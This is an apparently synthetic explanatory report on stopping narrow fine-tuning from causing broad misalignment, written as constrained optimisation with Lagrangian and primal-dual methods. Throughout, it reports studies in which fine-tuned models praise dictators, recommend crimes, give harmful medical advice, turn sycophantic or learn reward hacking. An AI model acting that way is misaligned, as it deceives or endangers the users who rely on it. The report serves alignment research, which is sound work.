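# Training a narrow behaviour without broad side effects, written as constrained optimisation

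## Why does training on a narrow task change a model's behaviour elsewhere?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples to teach it a particular behaviour, such as solving a certain kind of arithmetic problem. The narrow behaviour is the one the developer wants to teach, in the contexts where it belongs. Fine-tuning often also has side effects, which are unintended changes outside the task. For example, the model can become more flattering or more dangerous when answering questions the examples didn't cover. Avoiding side effects can be stated as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the developer maximises performance on the task subject to a limit on how much the model's alignment may worsen. Alignment here means, loosely, that the model behaves as its developers intend, helpfully, honestly and without doing harm.

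### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Pre-training sets the weights using a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning trains the assistant further on pairs of a prompt and the answer the developer wants.

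The quantity that this training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $x$ and an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Developers commonly count the answer tokens and leave out the prompt, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, did. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

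The loss is computed only on the prompts in the training data, but the same weights produce the model's answers to every other prompt. A training step that improves its medical answers therefore also shifts its answers about politics or poetry, and the loss puts no limit on that shift.

Many experiments on side effects use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor), where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. For a square matrix 5,120 numbers wide, a LoRA addition of rank 32 has about 330,000 entries, compared with about 26 million in the original matrix. Because the original weights are frozen, researchers can use the reference model, which is the model before the narrow training, without storing a second copy. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training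 Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, get the reference model's probabilities by running the text a second time with the LoRA addition switched off.

To compare the two models, researchers mostly use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ lies from another set $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

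Suppose a user asks whether to see a doctor about chest pain, and the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5 and 0.5. With $p$ as the new model and $q$ as the reference, the KL divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1)$, or $-0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$. Swapping the roles gives 0.37, so the direction matters. The divergence is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities, and it doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement. A new model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, which is surely better here, still has a divergence of 0.07 from the reference.

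### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training on a narrow coding task had unexpectedly broad side effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 coding examples. Every answer contained a security vulnerability, and none warned the user, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The resulting model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, according to Mew's *AIs behaving badly*. It also praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

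The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives 20% for eight selected questions and 6% for 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the team picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, which makes 6% the fairer figure for a broad set of questions. Science Media Centre Spain reported 0% for the original GPT-4o, and Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* gave 50% for the later GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

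Two controls suggest that the result is not just general degradation from fine-tuning. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user's prompt asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the answers in this educational version are identical to those in the harmful one. Something about giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user, rather than the code itself, seems to cause the change.

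Training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on incorrect answers in any of the areas made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

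The strength of the effect varies a great deal with the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. Since any fine-tuning can reduce alignment somewhat, they counted an open model as affected only if insecure code worsened its alignment significantly more than secure code did. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters and became misaligned late in training, after they had learned most of the coding task. Insecure code may be a weak trigger, though. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on bad medical data. Kaczér and colleagues point to experiments that produced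 the effect in models with half a billion parameters, with a rank-1 LoRA.

Results from small models or single datasets can also be misleading. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, insecure code led to between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational control to between 4.5% and 8.0%, so the runs did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the same model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples appeared to remove the misalignment permanently. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team had matched the lengths, a second round of bad advice misaligned the model again.

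### Two running examples

Two set-ups from Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues show what a developer might want instead.

The first is a model that should give bad medical advice and stay aligned on everything else. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on harmful medical answers and tested it on medical questions and on Betley and colleagues' broad questions. The model is useful only as a test case. The narrow behaviour and its spread are both easy to recognise, so one can tell whether a training method has kept the behaviour and prevented the spread.

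The other case is closer to what a developer might do. Google's small Gemma-2b-it model is trained to find greatest common divisors (the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6). Some training examples ask for a solution. In the rest, the user asks the assistant to confirm a proposed answer that is always right, so the assistant always agrees. No example contains sycophancy, which in this experiment means confirming a user's false claim even though the model gives the right answer when asked directly. But "agree with the user" fits these examples just as well as "check the answer, and agree if it is right".

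Training on this data improved the model's arithmetic, including modulo operations (remainders after division), which do not appear in the examples. It also made the model more sycophantic about divisors, other mathematics and, to a lesser degree, capital cities and medicine. The developer wants the arithmetic to generalise but not the sycophancy. This is harder than preventing all change outside the task, because some of that change is useful.

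Developers need to limit side effects because useful data can also teach a model unwanted behaviour. Azarbal and colleagues give the example of documents about reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. A developer who wants a model to know that literature might end up with one that reward-hacks. They also mention that the model card for Claude 4 reported a loss of alignment from training on AI safety data, and that one of them had fine-tuned a model on risky but apparently harmless economic choices and found that it came to prefer conspiracy-minded media. Discarding such data would avoid the problem but lose the data's benefits.

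Companies that sell fine-tuning also face this problem. Their customers send examples through an API (an interface that lets outside programs use the model) and get access to an adapted model whose weights stay with the provider. A customer can unintentionally produce a broadly misaligned model this way, and Kaczér and colleagues stress that the provider may not be able to tell from the examples. The provider would lose business if a safeguard also stopped customers' models from learning. Kaczér and colleagues therefore want a safeguard to prevent broad misalignment, leave the narrow behaviour possible, let the model learn harmless tasks well, and keep its answers coherent.

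### Competing explanations of the spread

When *Nature* published the work of Betley and colleagues in January 2026, Nature Asia's press release, *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), still described the cause as a matter for further research. There are several possible explanations, some of which could be true together.

One explanation is forgetting. Neural networks that train on something new tend to lose some of what they had learned before, which may include alignment. Giordani compared the probabilities that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave to a harmful answer from the original experiments, in which the model says it wishes it could kill humans who threaten it. The instruction-tuned version gave the answer a very low probability. The version with only pre-training and the version fine-tuned on insecure code both gave it much higher probabilities, close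 to each other. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* also gives some support to this explanation. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, its replicated GPT-4o proposed mandatory kindness and a global network of empathy centres, which is odd for GPT-4o but hardly malicious.

Forgetting probably can't explain all of the change. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on bad advice that had never had safety training, and so had less to forget, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their pre-trained ancestors question by question and found a correlation of only about 0.3 between their average harmlessness scores. If fine-tuning had merely returned the models to their earlier state, the correlation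 should be higher. Plain forgetting also doesn't explain why training on identical code does so much less harm under an educational prompt.

Another explanation is that the training activates a general persona, a malicious or reckless character that the model learned to represent in pre-training. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after training on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened the top ones. One of these, which they labelled "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

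Nadaf extracted a persona subspace (a few directions in the model's internal activity) from a Qwen model before any harmful training. Blocking those directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from one model. Blocking the persona directions also removed the narrow behaviour, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to keep it.

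*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the sharpest objection to the persona account. The researchers used the original model's internal activity to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the training data. The fine-tuned model gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Converting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, without changing its content cut misalignment by about half.

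Li and colleagues' results warrant some caution because they report the best-performing layer for each model, and in most of their datasets the prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer. Their main result would also fit a persona that appears more strongly near the training data, but not a complete change of character across all prompts.

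The remaining account is that the training data can fit both a narrow rule and a broad one. "Give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice" can fit a set of bad medical answers equally well, so the cross-entropy loss doesn't favour the narrow rule. Kaczér and colleagues summarise work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who argue that training arrives at the broad solution because that solution is more stable and requires a smaller change to the weights. This fits the persona account, since switching on a character the model already represents would require little change. Wang and colleagues draw a similar inference from reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a numerical reward and no example answers. Bad advice spread beyond the training task there too, which suggests to them that general misalignment is easy to specify.

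Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could find the narrow solution by chance. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They looked for runs that fitted the data at least as well as another run but stayed clearly better aligned, and found no convincing example. They tested only one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may still exist. But all the runs used the standard cross-entropy loss, which has no term that favours the narrow solution over the broad one.

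## How is the aim written as a constrained optimisation problem?

The constrained problem is to find the lowest task loss among those models whose alignment is still acceptable:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{align}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the task data. The alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$ rises as the behaviour the developer wants to preserve gets worse. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the highest alignment loss the developer will accept.

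The feasible set contains every setting of the weights that meets the limit. It is a region in a space with billions of dimensions, where each point is one setting. The task loss ranks the points inside this region but does not affect its location.

If ordinary fine-tuning would end inside the feasible set, the constraint is slack and doesn't change the solution. The constraint binds if the model with the lowest task loss lies outside the feasible set. The best permitted model is then normally on the boundary, where the alignment loss equals $\varepsilon$, and a slightly larger tolerance would allow a slightly lower task loss. In the divisor example, a limit on sycophancy would probably bind, because the user in the training data is always right. The same limit might be slack if the developer added examples in which the assistant corrects a wrong answer.

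This form treats the two aims unequally. A model that exceeds the limit is ruled out however well it performs the task, and staying well below the limit doesn't improve the objective.

### An early version for changing facts

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, used this form for a problem unrelated to alignment. They wanted to change a few of the facts that a language model had memorised and leave the others alone. When an athlete breaks the marathon record, for instance, the model should learn the new name without losing the rest of its knowledge. Write $D_M$ for the $m$ training examples that express the new facts, $D_U$ for the $n$ examples that express the unmodified ones, and $\theta_0$ for the original weights. The ideal problem is then

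$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in D_M} L(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x' \in D_U}\bigl(L(x';\theta) - L(x';\theta_0)\bigr) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance. The left side of the constraint is the average amount by which the loss on the old facts has risen.

Zhu and colleagues did not try to solve this problem directly, because enforcing the constraint was too expensive. One of their datasets, T-REx, has about 1.28 million training questions covering 34,039 facts, and in their main experiment they changed only 32 of those facts. They replaced the limit on the loss with a limit on how far the weights could move:

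$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| \le \delta.$$

The justification for keeping the weights close to their original values was local continuity. If the loss changes gradually near the original weights, a model that stays close to them can't have become much worse on the old facts. Measuring distance by the largest change in any single weight gave the most stable results. Under this measure, every weight must stay within $\delta$ of its starting value. After a training step, the algorithm returns any weight outside this range to the nearest edge. Training then requires only examples of the new facts.

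The replacement worked fairly well for small changes. Zhu and colleagues first trained BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, to answer 50.5% of the T-REx questions correctly. They then trained its last layer on 32 changed facts. Without a constraint, the model got 82.5% of the changed facts right but only 1.1% of the others. With the bound on the weights, it got 77.8% of the changed facts and 43.4% of the others. Changing more facts did more damage. With 512 changed facts, they tried training three layers separately, and the best of the three got 72.9% of the changed facts and 21.1% of the others.

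But the bound on the weights is not equivalent to the limit it replaced. Moving the weights a given distance can do a lot of damage in one direction and almost none in another, and the bound treats both the same. There is also no simple way to calculate the right $\delta$ from an acceptable loss of accuracy. If $\delta$ is too small, the model doesn't learn the new facts, and if it is too large, the result is ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the highest average of the two accuracies, so they still needed the unmodified facts to choose $\delta$, though not to train the model.

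They could list the facts they wanted to preserve. No such list exists for aligned behaviour, so a developer who uses the same formulation has to decide what to measure and on which prompts.

### Choices that separate the versions

One choice is whether to limit the alignment loss itself or its worsening relative to the reference model. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, limit the loss itself, averaged over a set of safe examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, start from the worsening on each example, a prompt $x_i$ with a safe answer $y_i$:

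$$\Delta_i(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \log p_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A value of 0.69 means the fine-tuned model gives the safe answer half the probability that the reference model gave it. Some safe answers are hard to predict even for a well-aligned model, so Entesari and Fazlyab subtract the reference model's loss to isolate the damage done by fine-tuning.

For an average over a fixed set of examples, limiting how much the loss worsens is equivalent to limiting the loss itself with a higher tolerance, because the reference model's average loss is a constant. Measuring the worsening still has a practical advantage. The reference model always meets the limit if $\varepsilon$ is not negative, so a solution exists and training starts inside the feasible set. With an absolute limit, a developer could choose an $\varepsilon$ that the reference model doesn't meet, and training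 would then have to improve the model's alignment as well as teach the task. The choice between the two limits matters more when each example's loss is compared with its own starting loss. This happens if the limit applies to every example, as *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) proposes, or to the share of examples that worsen too much, which Entesari and Fazlyab prefer to an average.

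Another choice is what to measure. A loss on examples requires good answers as well as prompts, and it is low if the model gives high probability to those particular answers. A developer can instead limit the KL divergence from the reference model on a set of prompts $A$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr] \le \varepsilon,$$

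where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. Worsening on one example can cancel out against improvement on another when the measure is a loss. The KL divergence is never negative, so nothing cancels, and improvements count against the limit just as damage does. That can make it too strict. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that, in training on harmful data, a strong KL limit on all tokens stopped the model from learning the task. The method proposed there therefore applies the limit mainly to "safety tokens", the tokens that matter most for the model's safe behaviour.

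A judge's score comes closer to what the developer cares about, because it measures the answers the model actually gives. Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, let the model write its own answer $\hat y$ and have another language model give it an alignment score $F$ between 0 and 1. Their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[1 - F(x, y, \hat y)\bigr] \le \varepsilon,$$

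where $y$ is the answer in the training data. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) has a related version that limits the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Finally, Chen and colleagues also analyse a bound on the distance between the weights, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, which needs no alignment data during training.

The tolerance means something different in each version. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 could be a small rise in the loss, harmful answers to one in 20 harmful requests, or a distance between weights. Comparing tolerances therefore doesn't show which of two methods is stricter, so researchers have to compare the trained models.

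The choice of prompts can matter even more than the choice of measure. Bhatt and colleagues apply their judge to the model's answers to the task prompts, so they don't need to collect separate alignment data. This suits their aim of keeping a model safe and truthful while it learns a task, but it would fail in both of the running examples. In the medical example, all the task prompts are medical, so a judge that checks for harmful advice would penalise the behaviour the developer wants to teach. In the divisor example, the user never makes a false claim, so the judge couldn't detect sycophancy even if the model had become sycophantic on other prompts.

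*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* uses a set of harmful requests to test whether the model still refuses them. This test would probably miss a model that recommends a crime in reply to an innocent question, which is typical of emergent misalignment. Entesari and Fazlyab use a larger sample, 5,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled safe in the public dataset BeaverTails, but it still covers only some of the ways a model can go wrong.

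### Separating the training data from the behaviour to be scored

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, published a problem statement in July 2025 that keeps these matters apart. They write $T$ for the distribution of task data, such as divisor problems, and $G$ for a distribution outside the task, such as everyday questions and other mathematics. Each has a training part and a test part. The developer trains the model on $T_{\text{train}}$ and $G_{\text{train}}$, and three scoring functions, for which higher is better, measure the result. One can write the three goals as making each of these as large as possible:

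$$s_{\text{task}}(\theta;\, T_{\text{test}}), \qquad s_{\text{capability}}(\theta;\, G_{\text{test}}), \qquad s_{\text{alignment}}(\theta;\, G_{\text{test}}).$$

In the divisor example, these would measure accuracy on new divisor problems, accuracy on modulo operations, and resistance to false claims. Capability and alignment need separate scores outside the task because a single limit on all off-task change, such as a tight KL limit, would restrict gains in modulo accuracy as well as increases in sycophancy.

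The statement has three objectives and no constraint. To turn it into the constrained form, one keeps task performance and capability as the objective and requires that the alignment score fall by no more than $\varepsilon$:

$$s_{\text{alignment}}(\theta;\, G_{\text{test}}) \ge s_{\text{alignment}}(\theta_0;\, G_{\text{test}}) - \varepsilon.$$

Solving this for many values of $\varepsilon$ would trace the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which neither side can improve without the other getting worse. Azarbal and colleagues plot their results this way, combining task performance and capability on one axis to make the plots readable.

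The developer can't train on $G_{\text{test}}$, because a model could then score well by learning the test answers. Azarbal and colleagues also deliberately limit the alignment data available for training. It makes up less than a quarter of the training data and doesn't cover the contexts in which the misaligned behaviour appears. For the medical example they use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and for the divisor example they use corrections of false claims about capital cities. They argue that any practical method has to work under such conditions, since a developer will never have examples from every context in which a model might misbehave.

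The problem is a little harder than it looks from the notation, because $G_{\text{train}}$ and $G_{\text{test}}$ are not random samples of the same prompts. If they were, good results on a large enough $G_{\text{train}}$ would be evidence of good results on $G_{\text{test}}$. Corrections about capital cities are not a random sample of all the prompts that users send, so this argument does not apply.

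A company that releases an aligned model may not release the data it used for alignment, so whoever fine-tunes the model has to use a substitute. Chen and colleagues therefore write the constraint on the substitute data but measure the damage on the original data. They prove bounds on that damage that depend on how similar the two datasets are.

Kaczér and colleagues also score broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour separately. To test whether a safeguard hinders learning in general, they fine-tune the model again on harmless datasets unrelated to emergent misalignment.

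### The medical example in full

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the original Qwen3-8B and $M$ the dataset of medical questions with harmful answers. Let $B$ be the distribution of all non-medical prompts that users might send, and $J(x, \hat y)$ the score from 0 to 100 that a judge gives to the model's answer. Azarbal and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 80, since the original model never scored lower than that. The problem the developer would like to solve is

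$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim M}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{x \sim B,\; \hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[J(x,\hat y) < 80\bigr] \le \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the developer accepts at most one misaligned answer per 100 non-medical prompts. If the original model's misalignment rate on $B$ is zero, as it was in the tests, a limit on the rate is the same as a limit on its increase.

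$B$ has to exclude medical prompts, because the constraint would otherwise forbid what the objective rewards. Someone must then decide what counts as medical, and a question about a dog's medicine or a crash diet could go either way. Scoring the task raises a similar difficulty. When Azarbal and colleagues tested the model on eight medical questions, they told the judge to mark an answer as misaligned only for its medical advice, so that general hostility wouldn't count as success.

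The developer can't train on this problem as it stands. Nobody can sample from every non-medical prompt that users will ever send, and the judge would have to read new answers throughout the training. The available data consists of about 300 prompts $a_i$ with good answers $b_i$, which lead to a problem that the developer can actually write down:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim M}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(b_i \mid a_i) + \log p_{\theta_0}(b_i \mid a_i)\bigr] \le \varepsilon', \qquad n \approx 300.$$

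The new tolerance $\varepsilon'$ is a rise in loss, and no formula converts it into a rate of misaligned answers. Azarbal and colleagues tested several methods that add a term for the alignment data to the task loss, but none that imposes a hard limit of this kind.

### How the written constraint can hold while the intended one fails

The written problem has a different measure from the intended one, and different prompts. Either difference can let a misaligned model through.

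A small change in the average loss can hide a large change in behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the probability of the first token in a 50-token refusal from 0.99 to 0.10 and leaves the others alone. The loss on the first token rises by 2.29, but the average over all 50 tokens rises by only 0.046. The model would satisfy a tolerance of 0.05, even though it now starts its answer with that token only a tenth of the time. Entesari and Fazlyab define the loss as a sum over the tokens, so the same change would count as 2.29 and be much easier to detect. The opposite error is also possible. A model that refuses just as often but in different words gives the old wording a lower probability, and the constraint then restricts its training for no benefit.

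A better measure doesn't fix the problem with the prompts. The table below compares four models in the medical example, using invented numbers.

| Model | Task loss | Worsening on the 300 examples | Worsening on all non-medical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad advice on medicine only | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Bad advice on everything except prompts like the 300 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
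| Bad advice on everything | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning would produce the model that gives bad advice on everything, since it has the lowest task loss. With a tolerance of 0.05 on all non-medical prompts, the best permitted model is the one that gives bad advice only on medicine. If the same tolerance applies only to the 300 examples, the best permitted model is the one that behaves well on prompts like those and badly on all others. A stricter tolerance wouldn't help, because this model does no worse on the 300 examples than the model the developer wants. The numbers depend on the assumption that a broader habit fits the training data slightly better. But even if the task losses were equal, the problem as written would give no reason to choose the narrow model.

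Azarbal and colleagues produced this kind of failure in a toy experiment. They taught a small Gemma model to name a colour when given a point on a square and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories, including animals, foods and positive emotions. The model learned the rule perfectly, even for new points and words. They then fine-tuned it on nine positive-emotion words with changed colours. It learned the new colours, but its accuracy in every other category fell to zero.

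Next, they added 20 examples that all used the same word from one other category, such as a food, and trained on the combined data. The model now gave the right colours for that word and for positive emotions, but it still failed on other foods and on the remaining categories. The exception was random strings of letters and digits, where training on one string restored much of the lost accuracy on others. Azarbal and colleagues describe the general pattern as a form of Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They imposed no formal limit in training, but the resulting model would have passed a limit on that one food word while getting other foods wrong.

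## Is adding a penalty the same as imposing a constraint?

A developer who wants to limit side effects often multiplies the alignment loss by a fixed number, adds it to the task loss and trains on the sum. In simple problems, the right number gives the same solution as constraining the alignment loss. For a neural network there may be no such number, and if there is one, the developer doesn't know it in advance. The developer can instead adjust the number during training until the model meets the constraint.

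### The Lagrangian

Both approaches use the Lagrangian, which combines the task loss with the amount by which the model exceeds the limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\bigl(L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \varepsilon\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

If the developer fixes $\lambda$ in advance, it is a penalty weight. The term $-\lambda\varepsilon$ is then a constant, so the tolerance $\varepsilon$ has no effect on training. The weight only sets how much an increase in one loss counts against a decrease in the other, and the developer finds out how much alignment the model lost only after training.

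To get the constraint back, $\lambda$ has to depend on the model. Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make the Lagrangian as large as possible. If the model exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can raise the total without bound. If the model is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than to cancel the second term, which leaves the task loss. The problem

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda)$$

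therefore has the same solution as the constrained one.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose we minimise $(\theta-3)^2$ over a single number $\theta$, subject to $\theta^2 \le 1$. The solution is $\theta = 1$, the permitted value closest to 3. For a fixed $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is lowest where its slope $2(\theta-3) + 2\lambda\theta$ is zero, at $\theta = 3/(1+\lambda)$.

| Penalty weight | $\theta$ | $\theta^2$ (limit 1) | Task loss |
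|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |

Only a weight of 2 gives the right answer. With a weight of 0.5, the solution violates the constraint. With a weight of 5, it satisfies the constraint by more than required and performs worse on the task as a result.

The correct multiplier is also the rate at which the best task loss falls as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best task loss from 4 to 3.81, about 2 times the extra 0.1. With a limit of 16, the constraint would be slack and the multiplier would be zero. A developer can't normally know the correct multiplier without solving the problem first.

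### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop using fixed weights for requirements they regard as non-negotiable. The basic alternative they describe is gradient descent on the weights combined with gradient ascent on the multiplier. For the problem in this report, it works as follows:

1. Start from the reference model with $\lambda = 0$.
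2. Take a batch of task data and a batch of alignment data, and compute both losses.
3. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \varepsilon)\bigr)$, where $\eta_\lambda$ is a step size.
4. Take one training step that lowers $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}$.
5. Return to step 2.

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model is below it. Setting its step size $\eta_\lambda$ to zero keeps $\lambda$ at its starting value, so a fixed penalty is a special case of this method. Researchers call the method primal-dual because the model's weights are the primal variables and the multiplier is the dual variable.

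In the small example, one can find the best $\theta$ exactly before each update of the multiplier. At $\lambda = 0$, $\theta$ is 3 and violates the constraint by 8, so a step size of 0.1 raises the multiplier to 0.8. That gives $\theta = 1.67$, which still violates the constraint by 1.78, and the next two updates raise the multiplier to 0.98 and 1.11. After ten updates, the multiplier is 1.57 and $\theta$ is 1.17. The multiplier approaches 2 and $\theta$ approaches 1, but $\theta$ violates the constraint throughout, so stopping early would leave a model that breaks it. With a step size of 1, the multiplier first jumps to 8, which pushes $\theta$ down to 0.33, and then comes back down. With a step size above 3, the multiplier would keep swinging around 2 without settling.

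The multiplier's step size also needs tuning, but Ramirez and colleagues argue that it is easier to tune than a penalty weight, because a bad penalty weight changes which problem is solved, while a bad step size only affects how well the intended problem is solved. They tested this on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as penalty weights and as step sizes. None of the penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The adjusted multiplier gave 84% accuracy at the 70% limit, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target.

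Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a penalty weight that worked. Each run also took only about five seconds, so the task is far smaller than fine-tuning a language model. Updating a multiplier should still add little overhead in fine-tuning. The overhead was about 5% in this experiment and under 2% in a larger one, whereas each additional penalty weight a developer tries requires a whole training run.

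They also accept that a penalty may be the better choice for a proxy quantity with no clear threshold. The loss on the 300 alignment prompts in the medical example is such a quantity. A tolerance on that loss still helps with accountability, because anyone can check whether the final model meets it, and loosening it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

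### Solutions that no penalty weight reaches

If both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the weights, some penalty weight gives the constrained solution. Neural networks are not convex, and then there may be no such weight. Suppose that training could produce only three models, with these invented losses:

| Model | Task loss | Worsening in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0 |
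| Intermediate | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the constrained problem selects the intermediate model. With a penalty weight $w$, the original, intermediate and fully fine-tuned models score $2.0$, $1.6 + 0.5w$ and $0.8 + w$, where lower is better. The intermediate model beats the original only if $w$ is below 0.8, and beats the fully fine-tuned one only if $w$ is above 1.6. No penalty weight therefore selects the intermediate model, even though it is on the Pareto front.

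Adding a penalty means minimising a weighted sum of the two losses. On a graph with one loss on each axis, this is like sliding a straight line towards the origin until it touches only the last available point. If the front, the curve of best available trade-offs, has a dent, the line never stops at a point inside it, whatever the weights. Imposing a constraint means minimising the task loss while keeping the other loss within a set tolerance, which works whatever the shape of the front.

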